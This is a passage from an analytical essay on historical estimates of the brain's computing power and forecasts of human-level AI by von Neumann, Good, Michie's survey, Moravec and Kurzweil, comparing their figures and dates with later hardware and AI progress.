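| Power per part | About 10⁻⁹ watts | 5 to 10 watts for a tube, 0.1 for a transistor | Brain ahead by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |

A neuron's speed depends on whether one counts its recovery time. A signal crosses a synapse in a few ten-thousandths of a second, but the receiving cell then needs time to recover before it can respond normally again. Von Neumann thought it fairer to count the full cycle. Counting only the crossing time would have reduced the machine's speed advantage to a factor of about a thousand, similar to Turing's figure.

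He then divided the brain's advantage in size by the machine's advantage in speed, and found that for the same volume or power, brain tissue performed about 10,000 times as many actions per second as 1950s electronics. He warned against taking this ratio too literally. Some steps can't begin until earlier ones have finished, so slow parts working side by side can't always replace a fast part working alone. And a machine that does parallel work one step at a time has to store intermediate results. He therefore expected brains and computers to be organised very differently, and computers to need relatively more memory.

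His figures also imply that the brain produces at most 7 × 10¹¹ responses a second, since each of its 10¹⁰ neurons can respond once every 0.015 seconds. Von Neumann noted that synapses might need to be counted instead of cells, which would multiply the number of basic parts by 10 to 100. The total would then be between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³, overlapping the bottom of Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. The agreement is partly luck, because this version has far too few synapses but has all of them working at almost 70 signals a second, far above the average rate in a living brain, and the two errors largely cancel.

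The brain's lack of precision puzzled von Neumann more than its speed. Nerves signal the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, usually 50 to 200 times a second in his account, which can convey a number to only two or three decimal digits. Computers of the time worked to ten or twelve digits because small errors grow during a long calculation, and he knew of no computer that could work reliably with only two or three. Two or three decimal digits is 7 to 10 bits, which is about the precision AI chips now routinely use for arithmetic.

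Von Neumann's memory estimate is his best-known number and probably his least reliable. He reckoned that a sensory receptor takes in about 14 distinct impressions a second, each worth one bit, and applied that rate to every neuron in the brain over a 60-year life of about 2 × 10⁹ seconds:

14 bits per second × 10¹⁰ neurons × 2 × 10⁹ seconds = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits

The sum is this large because he assumed that the brain never erases an impression, even one that has left the centre of attention. He therefore counted all the traffic through the nervous system as memory. This method also counts the same event many times, since a single flash of light can set off a long chain of neurons.

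Ralph Merkle, in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, calls von Neumann's figure almost certainly too large and describes an alternative that allows a few bits for each of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) instead used people's performance on memory tasks to estimate about 10⁹ bits, which matches Turing's figure for the imitation game and is nearly 300 billion times smaller than von Neumann's. Meister and Zheng found that human cognition runs at 10 bits per second. A person who took in and kept information at that rate for 60 years would accumulate 2 × 10¹⁰ bits. Estimates based on behaviour are low because they exclude whatever the brain stores but never uses, which is probably an advantage if the aim is to match what people can do.

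### Good's ultraparallel machine

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, tried to estimate what a brain would cost to build, which neither Turing nor von Neumann had attempted. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Ultraintelligence is a higher target than human-level AI, but Good thought that a machine of ordinary human ability could probably become ultraintelligent at double the cost.

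Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, about a million times faster than the brain, but he thought this would probably not be enough. The human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, and they work in parallel far more than any computer of the time did. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore need to be "ultraparallel", probably a vast network of artificial neurons with an ordinary computer attached for formal calculation. He suggested giving many of the machine's parts tiny radio transmitters and receivers to avoid wiring so many connections. Two artificial neurons would connect by using nearly the same frequency, and the machine would learn by improving the tuning.

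Good was less sure of this argument than his vocabulary suggests. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain may do much redundant work, and a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations. He added that ordinary computers could already store the ten million statements a person might learn in a lifetime. He was impressed by how easily human memory finds things, and doubted that a machine could match this without parallel hardware.

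Money was the larger obstacle. Good wrote that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", a thousandth of one economist's estimate of what John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world. A millikeynes was £100 million, or $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, enough for 28 million of the ten billion neurons needed.

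He didn't base his dates on these calculations. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he gave 1978 "for what it is worth". By 1965 he had become more cautious and wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge quoted that sentence in *Technological Singularity* (1993). No one had built such a machine by 1978 or by the end of the century.

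Good's predictions about design were more accurate. Clock speeds reached a billion cycles a second about twenty years later than he expected, but today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks running on chips that do thousands of multiplications at once. The networks are software, however, and don't use the radios he suggested.

### What 63 computer scientists expected in 1972

Turing and Good were unusually bold, and each gave only his own forecast. In 1972 Donald Michie, who founded the AI research group at Edinburgh, asked computer scientists working in or close to AI when they expected a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". He published the answers in 1973. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) counts 63 respondents, while the table in *AI Timeline Surveys* (AI Impacts, 2015) gives 67.

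Respondents seem to have had only five options, including 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Fewer than a third expected such a machine within 20 years, by 1992. Almost a third chose 50 years, or 2022, and the rest chose more than 50. The median answer was therefore 50 years. That figure is rough because the options were far apart, and someone who thought it would take 35 years had to choose 20 or 50.

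Michie's respondents had watched the field for about fifteen years and mostly expected to wait several decades more, contrary to the common story that early AI researchers all thought success was close. Grace points out that their median estimate was further off than those in almost all later surveys, which have tended to give 30 to 40 years. She also notes that the survey was large compared with the other evidence. The main collection of old AI predictions contains only eleven others from before 1980, so if those were more optimistic than Michie's respondents, they were the outliers.

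The story has some basis. More than a quarter of the respondents had been proved wrong by 1992, and those who chose 50 years were also too early, unless one judges the language models of 2022 generously. Researchers may also have been more hopeful in the 1950s, before anyone surveyed them. But most surviving forecasts from those years are public statements, and researchers who expected AI to take fifty years had little reason to make one. Grace notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than survey answers.

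### Is AI always twenty years away?

The collection that Grace used comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature there for predictions about AI made since 1950 and found 257. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

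The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial or superintelligent AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted. For phrases like "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the author meant a range or a deadline.

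| Group | Predictions | Dates 16 to 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 (34%) |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 (39%) |

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more, and Armstrong and Sotala found no visible difference between experts and non-experts. They took the cluster of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead as weak evidence that people prefer a date near enough to matter but far enough away that a wrong prediction won't embarrass them during their careers. They found little support for the idea that forecasters place AI at the end of their own lives, in time to be saved by it, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

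About two thirds of the experts gave a date outside the cluster, so "AI is always twenty years away" overstates these results. Good's 1962 guess of 1978 falls inside the cluster, but Turing's fifty years and the median answer to Michie's survey don't. Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern as the others. This seems less damning than it sounds, because a forecast made in 1970 could fail by 2012 only if its date was no more than 42 years away. Any collection of failed forecasts will therefore over-represent short-range ones.

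Grace found that an entry credited to Firschein and Coles appears to be an accidental duplicate of Michie's survey, which those two had only mentioned in a paper. Removing one of the 95 entries hardly changes the overall percentages, but it matters more for the early record, which has few entries. Armstrong's use of medians has a larger effect, because it reduces a survey of 63 people to a single data point with the same weight as one enthusiast's forecast to a journalist. A graph of the data therefore makes early opinion look more optimistic than it probably was.

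Armstrong and Sotala make a criticism that applies directly to forecasts based on hardware. They distinguish "grind", which is progress from steady work and money, from "insight", which depends on ideas nobody has had yet. People can predict grind fairly well, and computer speed is a good example. A forecaster who dates AI by when computers will match the brain's operations per second treats the whole problem as grind, which is legitimate only with an argument that no new insight is needed. Many forecasters gave no such argument. Turing did estimate the software work separately, though he then took his fifty years for granted.

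Later surveys asked for probabilities, which are more informative than single dates, but the answers still depend on who is asked and how. AI Impacts lists twelve surveys with a median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and the medians run from 2035 to 2074. Several of the earlier surveys drew respondents from conferences for people trying to build general AI, who are likely to be optimistic about their own projects. Wording can matter even more. In a 2016 survey, direct questions about human-level AI produced medians of 2056 or later, while questions about automating particular occupations produced medians of 2106 or later. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked roughly ten experts how far their subfields had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10%, which implies that the whole distance would take 200 years or more at a constant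 pace.

In the largest survey on the AI Impacts list, from 2023, 1,714 researchers who had published at leading AI venues estimated when there would be a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median estimate was 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier.

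## Hans Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, who worked at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for forecasting AI's arrival from progress in hardware. He spent some thirty years estimating when computers would match the brain, and believed that engineers with enough computing power would find the software by trial and error, as evolution had. His best-known estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it better than almost any other nerve tissue, and robot builders had written programs that did part of its job. Moravec could therefore use it to estimate how many computer instructions would do the work of a given amount of brain tissue, and then use the falling price of computers to estimate when machines would match the brain.

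### From one retina to 100 million MIPS

Moravec (1998) gives the fullest version of this estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* A human retina has about 100 million neurons. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through several layers to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell covers one patch of the image and signals a difference in brightness, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion). Moravec treats this as a million detections, repeated about ten times a second.

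Robot vision programs made similar detections in video images, using about 100 instructions for each one:

1,000,000 points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

He put the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, at about 100,000 times the size of the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

This falls in the middle of the range from the synapse sum, although Moravec counted no synapses to get it.

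The second multiplication is much less certain than the first. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness would be 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is 30,000 times as large. His ratio of 100,000 requires a retina that covers only about a third of a square centimetre. Comparing neurons instead of volumes changes the result far more.

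| Basis of comparison | Brain ÷ retina | Brain, in MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, as Moravec stated it | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Volume, from his dimensions for the retina | At least 30,000 | At least 30 million |
| Neurons (10¹¹ and 10⁸) | 1,000 | 1 million |

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 already ran at a few million MIPS, so by the estimate based on neuron count, the hardware for a human-level machine existed when the paper came out.

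The researcher Anders Sandberg, reviewing the paper in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), preferred the neuron count. He gave the brain 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons and concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But Sandberg's own ratio gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure too large. Moravec defended volume by arguing that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice their size, so evolution should maximize computation per unit of volume, however many cells that takes. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that retinal and cortical tissue are under similar pressures.

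Sandberg doubted that too. The retina is flat, highly optimised and very regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute more in the same space. Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would have used another structure if he had known a program to compare it with. He could not say whether his figure for the brain was too high or too low. It would be too high if the need to be thin and transparent had forced evolution to pack the retina unusually well, and too low if freedom from that constraint had allowed better designs elsewhere in the brain.

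Another difficulty is that a program can match the retina's output without doing the same computation. Moravec deliberately assumed efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together. His total allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. In a later essay, *ripples and puddles*, he wrote that simulating individual neurons would need more computing, perhaps much more, but programmers would not have to find the efficient shortcuts. A more abstract program might need much less computing but be far harder to devise.

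Working from the retina's output avoids any argument about what happens inside a neuron. When another commentator, Paul Hughes, asked about tiny structures within the cells, Moravec replied that the comparison covered every mechanism that contributed to the retina's results. But that holds only if all the results are known, and biologists have since found ganglion cells that signal more than edges and motion. A larger problem is that edge detection was one of the few functions of the nervous system that anyone had programmed. Nobody knew how many instructions it took to match a cubic centimetre of the tissue behind speech or planning, so the estimate assumes that the other 99.999% of the brain needs as much computing power per unit of volume as the retina, its best-understood part.

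Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, or a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain's computing power to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two players about equal.

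This is weak support, because he had no measurement of Kasparov's efficiency and the value he found plausible is the one that makes the calculation agree with his estimate. The check also depends on how Deep Blue played. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a mobile phone program, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. At 16,000 instructions per position, that is about 320 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's figure. Moravec's reasoning would give a far lower estimate of the brain's computing power if applied to the phone.

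Moravec's forecast of a date also depended on price. He thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available, and that human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) put the personal computers of 1999 at a millionth of the power required, a gap of about 20 doublings. The gap closes in 2019 if power doubles every year, as in the late 1990s; in 2029 if it doubles every 18 months, as was typical of the 1980s; and in 2039 if it doubles every two years, as it did earlier. Moravec's 1998 forecast was the 2020s.

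This forecast depends less on the brain estimate than on the assumed doubling time. Scaling by neurons divides the computing power required by 100, which is equivalent to fewer than seven doublings and brings the date forward by 7 to 13 years. Choosing between a one-year and a two-year doubling time changes the date by 20 years.

### How the estimates changed from 1974 to 1998

According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec based his first written estimate, in 1974, on switching operations instead of the retina. He compared those in the brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at about 10¹² operations per second. Transistor prices were falling a hundredfold every decade. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million single-chip computers in about ten years for a few billion dollars.

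Two years later, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) used an early form of the retina comparison. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and the eye handles ten images a second. Moravec assumed the visual cortex was a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation, such as sharpening an edge. Multiplying these figures gave 10¹⁰ point-operations a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million points, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced the gap to a factor of 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

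The essay's other method covered the whole brain and used information theory. If a system can move to any of N equally likely states in time t, Moravec defined its computing power as log₂(N)/t, in bits per second. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which could switch on or off a thousand times a second:

40 × 10⁹ bits ÷ 0.001 seconds = 4 × 10¹³ bits per second

By the same measure, a PDP-10 reached at most about 10⁷. The ratio is 4 million, which he rounded to "about a million". The measure is a poor guide to useful work, since a device that quickly emitted random digits would score very high. It also assumes that every neuron switches at its maximum rate, which is hundreds of times higher than the average firing rates in living brains.

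Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, kept the figures of 40 billion neurons and a millionfold gap. He wrote that 10,000 supercomputers, at the then-current price of $10 million each, should together be as intelligent as a person if they had the right program. He called the $100 billion total "an offer easily refused". But computing costs had fallen tenfold every five years, so he expected the power to be available "at great cost in a decade" and in a single $10 million machine by the end of the century.

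In a later version of the retina calculation, in his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec put the retina at 10⁹ operations per second and scaled up by neuron count to get 10¹³ for the brain. For the 1998 paper he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate another tenfold.

The table treats an instruction and a FLOP as equal and ignores inflation, so only large differences mean much.

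| Written | Brain, operations per second | Forecast | Hardware of that power and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10¹² | $1 million machine in 1986 | Between 1998 and 2004 |
| 1978 | 10¹² | $10 million machine by 2000 | About 1998 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million machine before 2010 | 2004 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 machine by 2030 | 2020 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 machine in the 2020s | 2020, in 16-bit arithmetic |

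The 1998 entry in the last column is based on Moravec's own prices for supercomputers, which come to very roughly $10 million per million MIPS. The 2004 entries refer to a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech, which cost about $6 million and exceeded 10¹³ operations per second. In 2020 the $500 PlayStation 5 reached 10¹³ operations per second, and Nvidia's $700 graphics card, the RTX 3080, could do about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ in the 16-bit arithmetic used for neural networks.

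The last result is the most favorable to Moravec. He rated computers with benchmarks that mix calculation with memory access and other work, and the main processor of a $1,000 computer is still far short of 100 million MIPS on such programs. But the graphics card reaches his figure on the arithmetic that AI mostly uses, which seems the more relevant test.

Only the 1976 forecast missed badly. It depended on computing becoming a thousand times cheaper in ten years, including a hundredfold fall in the first five as microprocessors spread into cars and washing machines. It also started from too low a price for computing. Moravec believed that $1,000 already bought a machine only somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, which ran at about 1 MIPS, but in the 1998 paper he dated that price to 1990.

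Moravec's later forecasts were for much cheaper machines, and this postponed the date more than the hundredfold rise in his estimate of the brain's computing power did. By the end of the 1970s he had given up on an Apollo programme for AI, and by the mid-1980s he had also given up on a supercomputer for it, which left machines that a laboratory or a household could buy.

Moravec's dates for machine intelligence were a separate forecast with less evidence behind them. In the 1978 article he noted that about 300 million years separated the first neurons from worms, worms from early vertebrates, and early vertebrates from people. He argued that technology had produced electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980, so truly smart ones should follow by 2010. The argument depends on milestones he was free to choose. By 1995 he had moved to a later date,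 saying in a *Wired* interview recorded by Elon University that by 2040 "there will be no job people can do better than robots". In 2000 he plotted the largest nervous systems against the memory of large computers and found the machines growing ten million times as fast, though he admitted that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec had to explain why AI had made so little progress while computers improved so much. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but he claimed that the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he thought barely matched an insect.

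As computing became cheaper, AI laboratories bought less expensive computers instead of faster ones. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest machines of the day, such as the IBM 704. Funders became less enthusiastic about the field in the 1960s and paid for medium-sized machines costing a few million dollars each. Researchers used ageing PDP-10s for nearly all of the 1970s. In the 1980s many groups bought Digital's VAX for $100,000, and later Sun workstations for $10,000, each still providing about 1 MIPS. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer provided as much. Prices could hardly go lower, so power began to rise, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

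Moravec thought that results had improved as computers became more powerful. About 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot he had worked on, took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles. In the 1990s, robot vehicles with around 100 MIPS drove across entire countries. On his scale for computer vision, 1 MIPS could track a white line, 10 could follow a complicated grey patch, 100 could follow a road, and 1,000 would be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. Programs for reading print also improved with computing power. At 10 MIPS they relied on features programmers had designed by hand, and above 100 they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

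Moravec used chess as his comparison case because computer companies lent their best machines to chess programmers for the publicity. Progress never stopped where researchers had the hardware. In 1978, a program from Northwestern University won a game against the international master David Levy on a 14-MIPS computer, about ten times as fast as earlier chess machines. By his account, going from hopeless play to beating Kasparov took forty years, a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

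The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had picked favourable cases. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because progress there looked limited by processing speed. They worked instead on problems that seemed limited by how much a program had to know, where faster computers might help little. Moravec answered that AI's founders had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought, since most intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as enormous knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of knowledge. Moravec answered only that computer power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances", and that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more powerful computers.

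In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), written about two weeks after the date on Moravec's essay, John McCarthy doubted that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He pointed out that a slow computer can still run a program slowly. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 should be able to process one picture fully in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that he should have been able to demonstrate vision if it lacked only computing power.

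This shows that Moravec had no vision program waiting for a faster machine, which weakens his claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. Speed may still have mattered, because finding a method takes many attempts, and someone who waits two days for each result gets fewer than 200 in a year. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

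### Supercomputers, graphics cards and deep learning

In 1998 Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough for human-level intelligence within a decade. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on the Linpack test in 2005, so his hardware forecast was right. But no human-level program appeared then or in the next fifteen years. If his estimate of the computing power needed was roughly correct, hardware alone was clearly not sufficient. Włodzisław Duch, another of the 1998 commentators, had warned that speed was only one necessary condition. He cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second and achieved little.

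Moravec replied to Duch that scale mattered much more than most AI researchers thought. He noted that a mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, whereas computers had fallen short of his estimate of the brain's computing power by a factor of a hundred million.

Moravec had already told Hanson that the fastest machines had done so little for AI because its researchers did not have supercomputers to experiment on. Weapons laboratories and codebreakers had nearly all of them. The parallel machines that did reach AI groups disappointed him. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways to run his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation.

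Hanson asked why, in that case, funders shouldn't dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked out an example in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary machines reach human-level AI in year 20, when their computers become powerful enough. Dismissing half and doubling the computing power of the rest saves one year. Keeping only ten, each with a $10 million supercomputer, saves six years, provided that ten people can make all the discoveries that 1,000 would have made. He thought they couldn't, because progress depended on a great many trials and some luck. Hanson pointed out that Moravec hadn't specified how many trials were needed or how they depended on people and machines, and without that the example can't show whether funders should replace researchers with supercomputers.

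Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, provides a better test. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network called AlexNet to recognise objects in photographs, and it made far fewer errors than rival programs in the main annual competition. They used two graphics cards that cost about $500 each and together did about 3 × 10¹² operations per second. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were about as fast but cost tens of millions of dollars. Yann LeCun and colleagues had already trained a small network of the same basic design to read handwritten digits in 1989.

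For fourteen years, there was a workable method and a few computers fast enough for it, but the breakthrough came when a graduate student could buy that power for $1,000. This is what we would expect if Moravec was right, and it is hard to explain if only new ideas mattered. But AlexNet also needed some newer training techniques and 1.2 million labelled photographs, which other researchers had collected from the internet. Hanson's distinction between speed and knowledge has also become less clear, because much of a language model's knowledge comes from using computing power to train it on text.

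Moravec's forecasts about robots were less accurate. In 2000 he suggested that the first "universal robots", able to do almost any simple chore, might appear by 2010 with a lizard-like 5,000 MIPS. Desktop computers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but the robots did not appear. He also expected machines to master seeing and moving first and then build reasoning on those skills, and he doubted that reasoning programs would ever acquire broad common sense. Language models have since advanced much further than household robots.

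Moravec was also wrong about how much people would pay. In 1998 his commentator David Villa thought a human-level machine would be worth $20 million. Moravec replied that it would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that nobody saw enough need for it. Companies now spend far more than that on training, because they can copy a finished model and sell it to millions of customers. Moravec had seen this advantage himself in the same 1998 paper, where he predicted that factories would train robot software on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside each robot, then copy the result into every machine. If each robot ran at his figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second, the factory computer would run at 10¹⁷, and would need about 36 days to perform the 3 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

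## Ray Kurzweil's estimate and the cost of emulating a brain

Moravec measured a small piece of the brain by what it accomplishes. Other forecasters added up the computation in the brain's parts, so their totals depend on how much they thought happens inside each part. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for machines that read print aloud and recognise speech, assumed that every connection between neurons performs a fixed number of simple calculations per second, which gave a total of about 10¹⁶ operations per second. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the computing power needed to run a detailed software copy of one particular brain, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a rough model to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows every molecule.

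### Kurzweil's count of connections

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil multiplied three round numbers, which he also uses in the essay *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

The third number is the weakest, because it is far above the average rate at which spikes reach a synapse. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, with one calculation per spike, the same multiplication gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

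In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil started from programs that engineers had written to do the work of a few small regions of the brain. He took the computing power each program needed and scaled it up to the whole brain.

| Region | Computing for the region, per second | Scaled up by | Whole brain, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (Moravec) | 10⁹ | 75,000, by weight | About 10¹⁴ |
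| Areas that locate sounds (Lloyd Watts) | 10¹¹ | 1,000, by neurons | About 10¹⁴ |
| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum (University of Texas) | 10⁸ | 10 million, by neurons | About 10¹⁵ |

Kurzweil thought the similar answers corroborated his approach. But he scaled the retina by weight and the other regions by neurons. Scaling the retina by neurons too gives 10¹², which makes the three results differ by a factor of a thousand. The sample is also biased towards sensation and movement, because engineers knew how to imitate the parts of the brain that handle them. Kurzweil allowed for some error by adopting 10¹⁶, ten times his highest result.

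That figure is for matching what a brain can do. Copying a particular person, with their memories and personality, might require simulating individual neurons and even parts of neurons. For this he returned to counting connections:

10¹⁴ connections × 200 signals per second ≈ 10¹⁶ signals per second

10¹⁶ signals per second × 10³ calculations per signal = 10¹⁹ calculations per second

He got the 200 signals by assuming that a connection needs five milliseconds to reset. He rounded the first product down from 2 × 10¹⁶, which was his entire 1999 estimate. The extra factor of a thousand covers the complicated interactions between signals inside a neuron. Both estimates use the same number of connections working at the same rate, and differ only in how many calculations they allow for each signal.

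### The $1,000 brain and the Turing test

The 1999 book predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020. In *The Singularity*, an early-2000s Edge talk, Kurzweil said the same machine was about twenty years away. By 2005 he had halved the requirement to 10¹⁶ and expected an ordinary personal computer to meet it by 2025. He thought specialised chips and spare capacity on the internet could bring the date forward to around 2020.

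Neither date proved correct. The RTX 3080, the 2020 graphics card that reached Moravec's figure, offered 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per $1,000 in 16-bit arithmetic, about a hundredth of the 1999 figure. The RTX 5080, which Nvidia launched at $999 in January 2025, does about 2.25 × 10¹⁴ in the same arithmetic, a factor of 44 below the lower 2005 figure. Nvidia's highest rating for the card, which uses 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half the work, is 1.8 × 10¹⁵, still less than a fifth of that figure.

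Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was much more accurate. He expected one to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer reached that speed on the Linpack test in 2011. Supercomputers could keep growing by adding processors, at a higher total cost, but a $1,000 machine could improve only if each dollar bought more computing.

Kurzweil expected computers to reach human-level intelligence and pass the Turing test by 2029. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on the Turing test prediction. Their rules are much stricter than Turing's five-minute test. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours apiece. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations doesn't settle the bet, but it makes 2029 look far more reasonable than it did in 1999. Kurzweil's forecast of intelligence may prove more accurate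 than his forecast of the hardware needed for it.

In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, Kurzweil (2002) wrote that far fewer people now doubted the hardware, but some still asked where the software would come from. He proposed reverse engineering the brain, a project he compared to sequencing the human genome. The language models that brought the Turing test within reach were instead made by training neural networks on text, without a working description of the brain.

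### Whether growth is faster than exponential

Kurzweil claimed that computing improves faster than exponentially. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, but he argued that computing's doubling time shrinks because people use each generation of technology to build the next. In his account, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end.

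This is why Kurzweil worried so little about errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power. He wrote that if the estimate was a thousand times too low, the delay would be only about eight years. If it was a million times too low, the delay would be fifteen years, and if it was a billion times too low, twenty-one. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so he was assuming that the first ten would take eight years, the next ten seven, and the ten after that six.

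Sandberg and Bostrom found much slower growth. They estimated that computing power per dollar, or the power of the largest machines, rose tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on which computers they included. At a constant rate, a thousandfold gain would take 11 to 19 years. From Kurzweil's own 1999 data, they estimated a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, or a thousandfold gain in about 20 years. When they fitted twenty-year periods separately, they found that progress slowed in the 1970s and 1980s before picking up again, which looks more like variation around a trend than steady acceleration.

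A software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists objected to how Kurzweil drew his curves. One graph had many points from the era of silicon chips and one much older point, and the fitted curve appeared to be a cubic, which can bend once in each direction. The old point pulls the left end of the cubic far down, which forces the right end to sweep upwards into the future. The acceleration therefore comes largely from the choice of curve and from a single point that belongs to a different technology.

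Data from the economist William Nordhaus, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, show how this could happen. Computing per dollar hardly improved before about 1940, when people calculated by hand or with mechanical devices. After electronic computers arrived, computing per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years. On a logarithmic scale, these two periods form two nearly straight lines, and a smooth curve drawn through both will bend upwards even if neither line does.

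The same engineer also objected that Kurzweil extrapolated a curve without asking what produced it. For decades, smaller transistors had also been faster and used less power, so designers could raise the clock speed with each generation. Chip engineers expected this to end soon, and it did in the mid-2000s. Kurzweil knew that individual technologies slow down, but he argued that another always takes over. In 2005 he thought the next would be three-dimensional molecular computing, with circuits that might grow in small chemistry flasks. Twenty years later, processors are still made of silicon in very large factories. Between the RTX 3080 and the RTX 5080, 16-bit computing per dollar rose by about a third in just over four years, while doubling every year would have multiplied it by at least sixteen. Nvidia put much of its effort into lower-precision arithmetic instead, which makes this comparison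 unfavorable to Kurzweil, but it gives no sign that the doubling time is shrinking.

### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

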